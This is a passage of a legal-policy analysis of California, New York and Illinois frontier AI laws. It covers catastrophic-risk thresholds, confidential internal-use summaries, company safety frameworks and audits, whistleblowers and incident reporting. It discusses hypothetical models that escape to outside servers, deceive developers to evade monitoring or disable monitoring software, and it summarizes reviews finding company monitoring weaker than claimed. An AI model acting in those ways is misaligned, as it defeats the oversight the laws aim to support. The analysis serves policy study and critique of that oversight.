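**Executives who use an obedient model to gain unlawful power.** A few executives direct an internal model to hack political opponents, blackmail officials and plan the takeover of a government. "Use" covers this internal activity, but the rest of the definition fits badly. The model obeys the executives, so it does not evade anyone's control, and its crimes have human supervision because the executives supervise them. Loss of liberty or of an elected government is neither injury nor property damage, so to count, the plot would also have to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.

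Lawyers could still make two arguments that the definition covers this case. If the executives set a goal in January and did not look at the model's work until June, their oversight was arguably not "meaningful". And if they hid the project from the board, the model might be evading the control of its developer, meaning the company, while obeying some of its officers. The company would reply that a corporation acts through its officers. On the ordinary reading, the case falls outside the definition. The committee's September analysis lists as a systemic risk the danger that people in control of powerful systems will use them to suppress dissent and spread propaganda, but the bill's three behaviors do not describe any of the systemic risks.

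**Harm spread over time.** An unsupervised model could steal $50 from each of 30 million bank accounts over three years. The thefts would total $1.5 billion and the behavior is on the list, so whether they count again depends on whether they are a "single incident". A regulator could argue that one continuous intrusion is one incident, even over three years. The Institute for Law & AI gives a deadlier example, in which one model threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times, and concludes that the risk might not be reportable.

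Other slow harms fall outside the definition for more than one reason. If AI systems gradually displaced millions of workers, there would be no single incident, no listed behavior and no obvious loss of property. Using AI systems to speed up AI research is not a listed behavior either.

### Whether the threshold is too high

State legislators have chosen similar numbers, as the comparison below shows. It draws mainly on CSIS, whose analysis runs through June 2026. The enacted wording and the July version of SB 53 come from the texts described above.

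| Bill | People harmed | Damage | Includes loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | No |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | At least 100 | $1 billion | No |
| California SB 53, July 2025 version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
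| Massachusetts S. 2630 (pending) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (pending) | At least 100 | More than $1 billion | No |

CSIS describes the thresholds as a number of deaths "and" $1 billion in damage, but under the enacted laws either is enough, and serious injuries count as well as deaths. CSIS also describes a shift from SB 1047's broad definition toward a narrower one. The kinds of harm covered did narrow, but between July and September 2025 California broadened the definition by halving the number of people who must be killed or seriously injured, even as it narrowed other parts of the bill.

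The case for a high threshold is that these laws exist for extreme risks. California's findings describe a need to alert the public to serious dangers from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. If a single death were enough, a framework would have to cover every way a chatbot's bad advice might kill someone, and an agency looking for signs of a pandemic weapon would have to search through thousands of lesser cases. Criminal law, product liability and privacy law already deal with smaller harms, and the California and New York acts expressly leave duties under other laws in place. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports complaints from industry representatives that even SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is too broad.

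Critics reply that people have to recognize a risk before they know its full size. The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold high and hard to calculate, particularly in a field where risks are new and uncertain, and worries that the threshold will deter whistleblowers. It notes that New York's general whistleblower protections cover significant harm to even one person. Luskin adds that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, protects people who report in good faith and sets no monetary threshold.

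Suppose an engineer finds that an internal model can break into a widely used brand of hospital software. A break-in might cause one clinic to lose a day of appointments, or it might cause intensive care units to fail in 300 hospitals. The likelihood of each outcome depends on how hospitals have set up their systems, which the engineer has no way to find out.

This objection is stronger for employees than for companies. A framework must describe the capability thresholds that the company uses to identify dangerous models, so the company doesn't have to estimate the number of victims before testing whether a model can break into hospital software. An employee deciding whether to speak up has to judge the size of the danger alone, and could lose their job over it. Even if the required number of victims were lowered to ten, the employee would still have to guess whether the danger was that large.

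A definition based on what a model can do would help more. The July version partly provided one through a separate term, "dangerous capability", which the September amendments merged into catastrophic risk. Even in the July version, whistleblower protection depended on catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to tie the protection to the capability itself. California's annual review of definitions does not cover catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois agencies have a wider mandate, since their annual reports must include any updates they recommend to their acts.

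## The confidential summaries of risk from internal use

The internal-use summary is the only filing in the three acts that deals solely with the risks from a company's own use of its models. If a company never releases a model, the summary may be the only account of that model's risks that any outsider receives. The acts leave nearly all of the summary's content to the developer, who therefore largely determines how much a state learns from it.

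### What a developer has to send

The developer first assesses whether its own use of its frontier models could lead to a catastrophe. It then sends a summary of the assessment to the state agency that administers the act: the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, or the emergency management agency in Illinois. The developer does not have to send the assessment itself.

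The default interval between summaries is three months in all three states, but a developer can follow another "reasonable schedule". California's act, in AGORA's copy, lets the developer set that schedule by notifying the office in writing. The office has no power under the act to refuse, though the attorney general could argue in court that a schedule was unreasonable. Under the text on the New York State Senate's website, the developer can only request a different schedule, which needs the office's agreement. The act published by the Illinois General Assembly also mentions the agency's agreement, but it is unclear whether the schedule itself needs that agreement or only later updates do.

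A company could therefore inform California by letter that it will file once a year and start doing so, while New York could still require four filings a year. In practice the difference may not last, because a company that has to write a summary every quarter for New York would save little work by sending California fewer.

None of the acts lists what the summary must contain, although the form for a critical safety incident has four required fields and a large developer's transparency report must summarize four topics. A developer does not have to name the model, say how many staff use it, describe which systems it can access or explain how the developer tested it for danger.

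One company could send forty pages on its internal models, while another sends one sentence saying that it assessed the risk this quarter and judged it low. A regulator could object that the sentence gives a conclusion, not a summary of an assessment. All three acts penalize a failure to send a "compliant document" but give a court little to measure compliance against.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection because it also covers statements that are not public. If a company's summary called its monitoring reliable even though tests had shown that a model could usually get past it, the company would break the law unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

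A company that leaves out a bad result is harder to catch. When a company redacts a document published under the acts, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted information for five years. Those rules do not apply to the internal-use summary, because it is not published. The company can omit a result from the summary without saying so, and the acts do not require it to keep the full assessment.

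Lawyers have also questioned which assessments the summaries must cover. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a law-firm blog post, suggests that "internal use" in California's act may refer to updates or modifications of a model. On that reading, a company might not have to provide a summary for a model that its staff used all year but did not modify. But in the legislative history, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the summaries as covering assessments of "models that developers use for internal purposes".

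### Whether a company can report less by assessing less

The duty covers "any assessment", so a company has something to report only after it has made one. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this kind of rule gives companies an incentive to skip risk assessments or make them less rigorous if the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessments.

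Suppose company A checks every month whether its coding agent could disable the software that monitors it, while company B does one general review each December. If both file quarterly, A has three assessments to summarize each quarter, and B has none until the end of the year. A will probably also report a greater number of alarming findings because it checks more often. An official comparing the two companies' filings could easily conclude that A was more dangerous.

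The main reply is that a company cannot stop assessing altogether. Under item 10, its framework must cover how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, and the company must follow that framework. The acts also define a framework as a set of documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document that provided for no assessments would hardly qualify. The framework is public, so if company B's framework gave the interval between reviews, outsiders could see that B reviews the risk only once a year.

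This reply answers the claim that a company could lawfully assess nothing, but not Arnold and Llerena's point about rigor, because item 10 sets no frequency, method or standard of evidence. Company B could promise in its framework to assess internal use "regularly, using appropriate methods" and still do roughly what it does now.

A company also has some choice over what it calls an assessment. A formal report on whether a model could escape from the company's servers is clearly an assessment, while a researcher's message to colleagues about a worrying test probably is not. Capability tests, such as a measurement of how well a model breaks into computer systems, are less clear, because a company could say they measure skill and not risk. But item 2 of the framework covers thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so a test that compares a model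 with those thresholds looks like part of a risk assessment. Even then, a company that tested the model only for misuse by customers could argue that the assessment did not concern internal use.

The acts do not make clear whether a company with no new assessment must file anything. If the California office received nothing from company B in April, it could not tell whether B had nothing to report or had broken the law. Requiring a short statement that no assessment took place would remove the doubt, and New York's office could probably impose that requirement by rule. In Illinois, the annual audit that starts in 2028 should help, because it covers compliance with the section of the act that requires the summaries.

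Arnold and Llerena want to keep periodic reporting but set minimum requirements for the assessments. They cite an argument by METR and other evaluation organizations that regular reports save time and avoid the pressure to rush an assessment just before a product launch. They add that laws could let companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that a company would not suffer for finding problems early.

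### Who may read the summary

All three states keep the summaries from the public, but they differ on which officials may see them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access | Personnel with "a specific need to know" | Personnel "authorized to know" | Personnel with "a specific need to know" |
| Express power to send summaries to other government bodies | None | Yes, at the office's discretion | None |
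| Public records law | Exempt | Exempt, but the clause refers to the wrong section | Exempt |
| Content of the agency's annual report | Critical safety incidents | Incidents, and anything else the office considers relevant to model safety | Incidents, and anything else the agency considers relevant to model safety |

California's legislature kept assessments of internal use confidential because, according to its findings, publishing them could endanger people or hamper officials responding to an incident. For example, a summary explaining how a model got past its monitoring could help someone steal or misuse the model.

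California's sharing clause allows the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services to send reports of critical safety incidents and reports from covered employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Covered employees are the safety staff whom the whistleblower rules protect. The clause does not mention internal-use summaries. The next subdivision exempts incident reports, employee reports and reports of assessments of internal use from the public records law. Because the drafters included the summaries there, a court would probably infer that they left them out of the sharing clause on purpose. The Assembly committee's analysis also lists only incident reports and employee reports as documents the state may pass on.

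The opposite reading is also possible, because the clause grants a permission and nothing in the act forbids the office to share a summary. The access rule refers to "personnel" with a need to know and doesn't limit the word to the office's own staff, so a federal security official might qualify. But the act does not clearly authorize the office to send a summary to the federal government.

Oddly, this means that if a safety employee told the attorney general that an internal model was dangerous, the state could forward that report to the governor, but it would have no express power to forward a company's own summary describing the same danger. Only the attorney general can sue a company for failing to send a proper summary, yet the summary goes to a different office. An investigator looking into a violation could make a good case for needing the summary, but the act does not directly provide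 for sharing it.

Illinois's sharing clause is narrower still and names only incident reports. But the Illinois attorney general is in a better position than California's, because the Illinois act makes both the agency and the attorney general responsible for limiting access to the summaries, which implies that both may hold them.

New York's office must consider sending the summaries to the state's attorney general. It may also send them to "other governmental entities," a phrase not limited to New York bodies, after considering factors such as ongoing risks and the need for coordination. From January 2027, a federal agency could therefore receive a company's summary from New York even if officials in California and Illinois believed they could not send their copies of the same document.

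New York also exempts the reports it transmits from its own public records law. That exemption would not bind a federal agency, which would have to apply the federal public records law, including its protections for confidential business information.

The New York act's main exemption cites the wrong section. It exempts reports on internal use filed under section 1421, but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. The mistake probably arose because New York copied California's act, which puts that duty and the transparency rules in the same section. A journalist could argue that the summaries are therefore open to public request. A court would more likely treat the reference as a drafting error, since the act also requires a channel for submitting the summaries confidentially.

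Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict sharing at all. They argue that assessments of internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that states often lack the resources and expertise to act on it. They say the information is much less useful if "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". The case for restriction is that each additional recipient could leak the document, and that companies may write less frankly if they expect it to be shared. New York's approach seems the better compromise, since its office can weigh those dangers case by case and still warn another government when it needs to.

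Restrictions on sharing would matter less if the receiving agency had to study the summaries itself. All three acts require officials to review the incident reports that developers submit, but none expressly requires anyone to review the internal-use summaries. The acts also do not require the agency to reply to a summary, and they give it no specific power to demand the assessment behind it.

### What the agencies have learned so far

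Only California can have received summaries under its act in 2026. Developers submit these periodic summaries through an online portal that also takes reports of critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes the portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The page repeats the statutory duty but offers no template, minimum length or list of questions. It also does not give the number of summaries received or name any company that has filed one.

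If the four companies that METR lists as covered had followed the default schedule and assessed internal use each quarter, California would have received about twelve summaries by early October. No public record appears to show whether it did. The office's first annual report, due in January 2027, does not have to include this information, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

The public has learned more from voluntary work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The exercise covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, within the first quarter of California's reporting duty. METR published its findings and disclosed whether the companies had withheld information important to its conclusions. An internal-use summary for the same weeks would have gone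 only to the state, with no similar statement about withheld information.

Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models that staff use will usually be more capable than the public ones. They add that the gap between what insiders and outsiders know could widen if companies use those models to speed up their own research. They see this as a problem for democratic government as well as for safety, since officials who do not know what the best models can do will struggle to act quickly or well.

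The developer decides how far the summary narrows that gap. The summary doesn't have to identify models, so a company could file a truthful one about "our frontier models" without revealing that it had built a much stronger model since the last filing, and the agency would have no particular reason to ask whether it had.

Even a frank summary might be hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can easily check. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If two companies both reported "low" risk, California could not assume they meant the same thing or had comparable evidence.

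### What a fuller account contains

Anthropic's published *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a useful comparison because it deals extensively with internal use. The report is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. It covers the dangers of misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

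The misalignment section divides the argument into numbered claims, so that a reader can reject one and see what follows. Some are about the models, such as the claims that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment. Others are about safeguards, such as whether Anthropic would catch a harmful action in time. The section also describes the review before staff start using a model, and a long appendix explains how Anthropic monitors internal use, how it tests the monitoring and where the monitoring falls short. The report also covers "Model 2", an internal-only model that was Anthropic's most capable on July 15, 2026, the date the assessment applies to.

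One of the numbered claims covers certain kinds of misalignment for which Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use. If that is right, the acts require the more detailed account for the less dangerous activity.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR and published on October 20, assesses whether Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers used only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. After Anthropic gave feedback, the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change their conclusions.

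Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training, which is meant to give a model the aims its developer intends. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. Safeguards that keep the risk low may still work on a somewhat stronger model, but if the risk is low because the model cannot yet do great harm, each improvement in capability makes the rating less reassuring. An agency that received a summary with only the word "low" would not know which reason applied, or whether to worry about the company's next model.

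The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports having a confidential channel to the state, since companies may not publish some of the most revealing evidence. But the acts do not require a developer to include such examples in its summary, so California could receive a summary less informative than the report Anthropic had already put online.

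METR had much greater access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. A state agency with only the company's summary would lack the data to make such a judgment independently.

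## Company-written safety frameworks and who checks them

The three acts contain few safety rules of their own. They rely mostly on the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer sets out how it will assess and manage catastrophic risk. The company must follow its framework, and the state attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. METR therefore describes the framework's commitments as legally binding. But the company decides how demanding those commitments are and can change them later.

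### How a promise becomes binding

California's act, in AGORA's copy, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the other two acts use the same words. The framework must cover ten topics, but the acts mostly let the company choose its approach to each. One topic is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment" because a company must explain how it uses outside evaluators but does not have to submit to an audit.

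Suppose a company's framework says, "Before more than 100 employees use a new frontier model, we will test whether it can disable our monitoring software." None of the acts requires that test, but having made the promise, the company would break the law if it gave 500 employees a new model on March 1 and did not run the test until April. The attorney general would need to show only that the company made the promise and failed to keep it, not that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed.

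A vaguer promise would be much harder to enforce. If the framework said only that the company "takes appropriate steps before wide internal use", the company could argue that a conversation between two managers was an appropriate step. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because naming a specific test and number of users puts them at greater risk of a fine. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" should help from January 2027, at least if companies keep using a single framework for all three states.

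Companies may also redact parts of a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the company in the example redacted the number 100, the promise would presumably still bind it, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept it. The company must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could still check.

### How a company can withdraw a promise

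A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, but it can change the framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not need the state's permission or have to show that the new version is as protective as the old one. The acts set no standard for the justification, although a company that gave a false reason might violate the ban on misleading statements.

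If the company in the example dropped its testing promise on May 1 and gave 500 employees another new model on May 2, it would have until May 31 to publish the change. For most of May, the public could be reading a promise the company had already abandoned. The company would argue that a 30-day period makes little sense unless changes can take effect before publication. The attorney general could reply that the company must comply with the framework it has published, and that knowingly leaving an abandoned promise online is misleading. The acts do not settle which reading is right, so a cautious company would publish the change before acting on it. Either way, the change would not excuse the rollout in March, when the promise was still in force.

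In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy dating from 2023. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Next Web reported in November that the organizers of a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe had cited the decision.

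SB 53 probably did not prevent Anthropic from revising the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had described that policy as voluntary and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act. Unless the compliance framework incorporated the commitment, the attorney general could not have enforced it as part of that framework. Even if it was incorporated, Anthropic would only have had to publish the revision and give its reasons, which it did anyway.

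Other companies could also put their most demanding promises in a voluntary policy and more modest ones in the binding framework. The law would still apply in part to the voluntary policy, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### False statements and fines

Under that ban, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. A company has a defense if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

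Both conditions have to hold. A company might announce that it has tested every internal model as promised when one test never took place. It would have a good defense if its compliance staff had checked the records but an engineer had falsified an entry. Good faith alone would not be enough if an executive had believed the claim without asking anyone.

The ban on misleading statements does not prevent a company from setting low standards if it describes them honestly. For example, a company that tests its internal models once a year, and says so, does not violate the ban.

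The main penalty clauses in all three acts apply when a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. The Illinois clause also covers failure to have an audit. None of these clauses lists skipping the annual framework review, so the attorney general could seek a fine for that only if the framework itself promised a review.

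The fines are small for large developers. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in under half an hour. New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for violations after the first. From 2028, when Illinois's framework requirement takes effect, a company that broke one promise in its framework could be fined for a first violation in all three states, for a total of up to $3 million.

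The acts do not explain how a court should count violations, so the total could be much higher. If 500 employees used an untested model for 30 days, the company might have committed one violation, 30 or 500. At California's maximum, the fines would be $1 million, $30 million or $500 million, although the court would have to consider how severe the violation was.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are monetary. The penalty clauses do not mention orders to stop using a model. To get such an order, the attorney general would probably have to rely on other state laws, which the acts leave in place.

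The first public complaint came about six weeks after California's act took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring protections against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It described the framework's wording as ambiguous and said it had meant to require those protections only for models that combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, which in its view this model had not shown.

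The dispute shows how much depends on the wording of a company's safety framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but it is unclear whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. If they did not, a company could benefit from its own unclear drafting and then rewrite it. As of early December 2026, California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

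### What the Illinois audit can find

Of the three acts, only the Illinois act requires a regular check by someone outside the company. From 2028, an independent third party must audit each large developer annually for compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls.

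In the example of the 500 employees, the auditor could compare the dates of the rollout and the test and report that the company had broken its promise. The attorney general could then use the report as evidence. But if the company had run the test on time and wrongly concluded that the model was harmless, the auditor could still find that it had complied. METR describes the audit as procedural because the act doesn't direct the auditor to assess whether the models are safe.

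The audit could go slightly further than METR suggests. Section 10 bans misleading statements, so an auditor who took that ban seriously would have to ask whether the company had reasonable grounds for calling a risk low, which is a narrower question than whether the risk is low. The audit does not cover the whole act, because the duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections.

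Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie the auditor's pay to the results. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

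The state may see little more of the audit report than the public does. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. They can also request access to the report, but the act describes that access as "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from the public records law, so the drafters evidently thought the state might obtain some.

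The company must keep the full report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", which is hard to apply to a company that uses its models only internally. The act also sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

A smaller Illinois measure that starts in 2027 requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, which should make it easier for researchers to compare companies.

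### Registration and New York's power to make rules

New York and Illinois require large developers to submit disclosure statements. These resemble a license, but neither act authorizes the agency to reject a statement because a company's models are unsafe.

The New York and Illinois agencies must each publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so outsiders will see which companies accept that the law covers them. California has no such list, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether its law covers a private company, whose revenue and computing power may not be public. A company that fails to file in New York or Illinois faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than the maximum for a single broken promise.

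New York's power to make rules and add disclosure requirements may matter more. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the new office could, for example, consider requiring information about what happened after a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services, which will house the office, has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

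The office could use this power to require more specific frameworks. For example, a rule might say that describing internal use "in detail" means naming the tests a model undergoes before staff use it and the person who reviews the results. A promise to take "appropriate steps" would then not be enough. The office probably could not ban the use of a model that did badly on those tests, because the act gives it no express power to set safety standards and the legislature had just removed the original ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk.

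California's Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, but it has no general authority to define what a good framework contains.

### Employees who report problems

Until the Illinois audits begin, employees may be the only people able to reveal that a company has skipped a promised internal test. California and Illinois give whistleblower protections to the companies' safety staff. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on the state's general protections.

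A covered employee in California may report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The list leaves out journalists and, more surprisingly, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports. Illinois's otherwise similar list includes the state's emergency management agency.

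California's general whistleblower statute partly fills this gap because, as METR explains, it covers reports to a government agency. A company that breaks a promise in its framework violates SB 53, so an engineer who trained the model could report the missing test to the Office of Emergency Services even without a safety role.

The same engineer would have less protection if the company had kept all its promises and the model was dangerous anyway. There would be no violation of SB 53 to report, and the act's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger covers only safety staff. Contractors have even less protection because the whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois acts refer only to employees, although a contractor who tests models every day may know more about a skipped test than most of the permanent staff.

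Illinois gives ordinary employees more protection than California does. Its act amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith, and it does not limit who may receive the disclosure. METR suggests that this may cover disclosures to the press or the public. The Whistleblower Act already protected employees who told a government agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if it did not threaten more than 50 people. An engineer in Chicago who reported a dangerous but lawful model would therefore be better protected than one in San Francisco relying on SB 53.

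California's act has stronger remedies for the employees it does cover. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. A court can block the retaliation while the case continues and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. The whistleblower section of the Illinois act contains none of these provisions.

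California's SB 53 already requires anonymous internal reporting, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents all three as ways in which Illinois goes beyond California. Its whistleblower chapter is broader than the rest of the act in that it covers catastrophic risk from any foundation model at a frontier developer, so a safety employee could report such a risk from a model below the 10^26 threshold.

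Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish every year anonymized information about covered employees' reports. The first publication may show whether anyone has used the new protections.

### Whether disclosure is enough

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety. People who favor starting this way generally rely on four premises:

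1. AI changes too quickly for legislators to write detailed safety rules that remain useful.
2. Developers understand their models better than officials do, so they should design the safeguards.
3. Companies take more care when they have to publish their promises and can be fined for breaking them.
4. What companies disclose will help legislators write better laws later.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group and the main critic considered here, accepts in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 is "a good first step for transparency". But it argues that the act lacks verification,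 standards, a way to stay up to date and any emergency response.

A law that names a particular test in 2025 may well be useless by 2027, because models already pass the test or researchers have found a better one. ARI agrees that the technology moves quickly, but concludes that an expert agency should have the power to set standards and adjust the rules, including which models and incidents they cover.

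Disclosure laws can also become outdated. California's annual review covers only the definitions of "frontier model" and the two developer terms, not "critical safety incident" or "deploy", and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. ARI thinks California's legislature could probably update its law when necessary and worries more about Congress, which can take years to amend a law even when most people agree on the change. Rapid change is therefore a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against letting an agency set them.

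*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, supports an approach based on this premise about expertise. ARI responds that SB 53 relies on trusting companies but provides no systematic way to check them, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which warned that tobacco companies had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

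*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, similarly complains that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. It recommends a system of independent verification organizations, which its author helped develop and therefore has an interest in seeing adopted. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* is more cautious about private verifiers. It would require the government to approve them and keep the authority to act when they fail.

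Illinois addressed part of this criticism after ARI's 2025 paper. Its auditors will check whether companies keep their promises, but not whether those promises are good enough. A company's expertise is a reason to let it design its own safeguards, but there is little reason to let it alone judge whether they work.

AEI values mandated transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. ARI objects that SB 53 doesn't stop a company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

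This overstates the problem a little. A document that openly refused to manage catastrophic risks would probably not meet the act's definition of a framework, though a short one with weak measures probably would. But ARI is right that the act itself never requires a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a deployed model. The company has that duty only if its framework promises to do so, and it could remove that promise as long as it explained why within 30 days.

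ARI cited New York's original RAISE Act as an example of a proper standard. That version required reasonable safeguards and banned releases that posed unreasonable risks. Since the March 2026 rewrite, none of the three laws sets the kind of minimum ARI wanted.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last, and hope the evidence it produces will lead to better policy. ARI worries that a disaster could come first. If officials learned that a catastrophe was imminent, they would need a plan and the legal power to respond, and SB 53 gives them neither. The evidence also arrives slowly, since California's first annual report on incidents is due a full year after the law took effect.

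In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes mandatory vetting now, rather than after more evidence arrives, to decide whether frontier models are safe to release. The United States already does this for other products that affect public health and safety. Sexton concedes that catastrophic harms from AI were still theoretical in August 2026 but argues that the capabilities behind them, especially in cybersecurity, were already real.

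Vetting models at release would do little about internal use, because a company could rely on a model for months before submitting it, or never submit it. A safety standard for internal use would have to apply before staff began relying on the model, as New York's original act would have done.

ARI wrote its critique to oppose copying SB 53 into federal law, and it is most persuasive on that point. As a first stage, the state laws improve on purely voluntary policies because a company can now be fined for ignoring its own rules. They are less convincing as a permanent arrangement because they allow a company to withdraw a safety promise even when keeping it would delay a valuable model, which is when withdrawal is most likely.

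## When deception by a model must be reported

A company writes its own safety framework, but the acts themselves define the critical safety incidents it must report. The definition is the same in all three states and covers models that have never left the company. AGORA's copy of California's act sets out four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
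2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to further conditions.

Only the deception category applies before anyone has been harmed. If foreign spies copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would have to report the theft only if someone died or was injured as a result. Loss of control is also reportable only if it causes death or injury, so a model that escaped to an outside server and ran there for a month without hurting anyone would not qualify. The injury need not be serious, so a broken wrist would be enough.

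The amount of harm the second category requires is less clear. Arnold and Llerena read it as requiring casualties or property damage that meet the full catastrophic threshold. If an attack that could have killed hundreds killed three, a company could argue that the catastrophic risk never materialized.

The harm requirement was partly a late change. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in September 2025 narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The change fits poorly with the legislature's findings, which describe incident reports as a way to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge.

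The deception category is easy to overlook. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, describes the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and does not mention deception.

### The six elements, starting with the model

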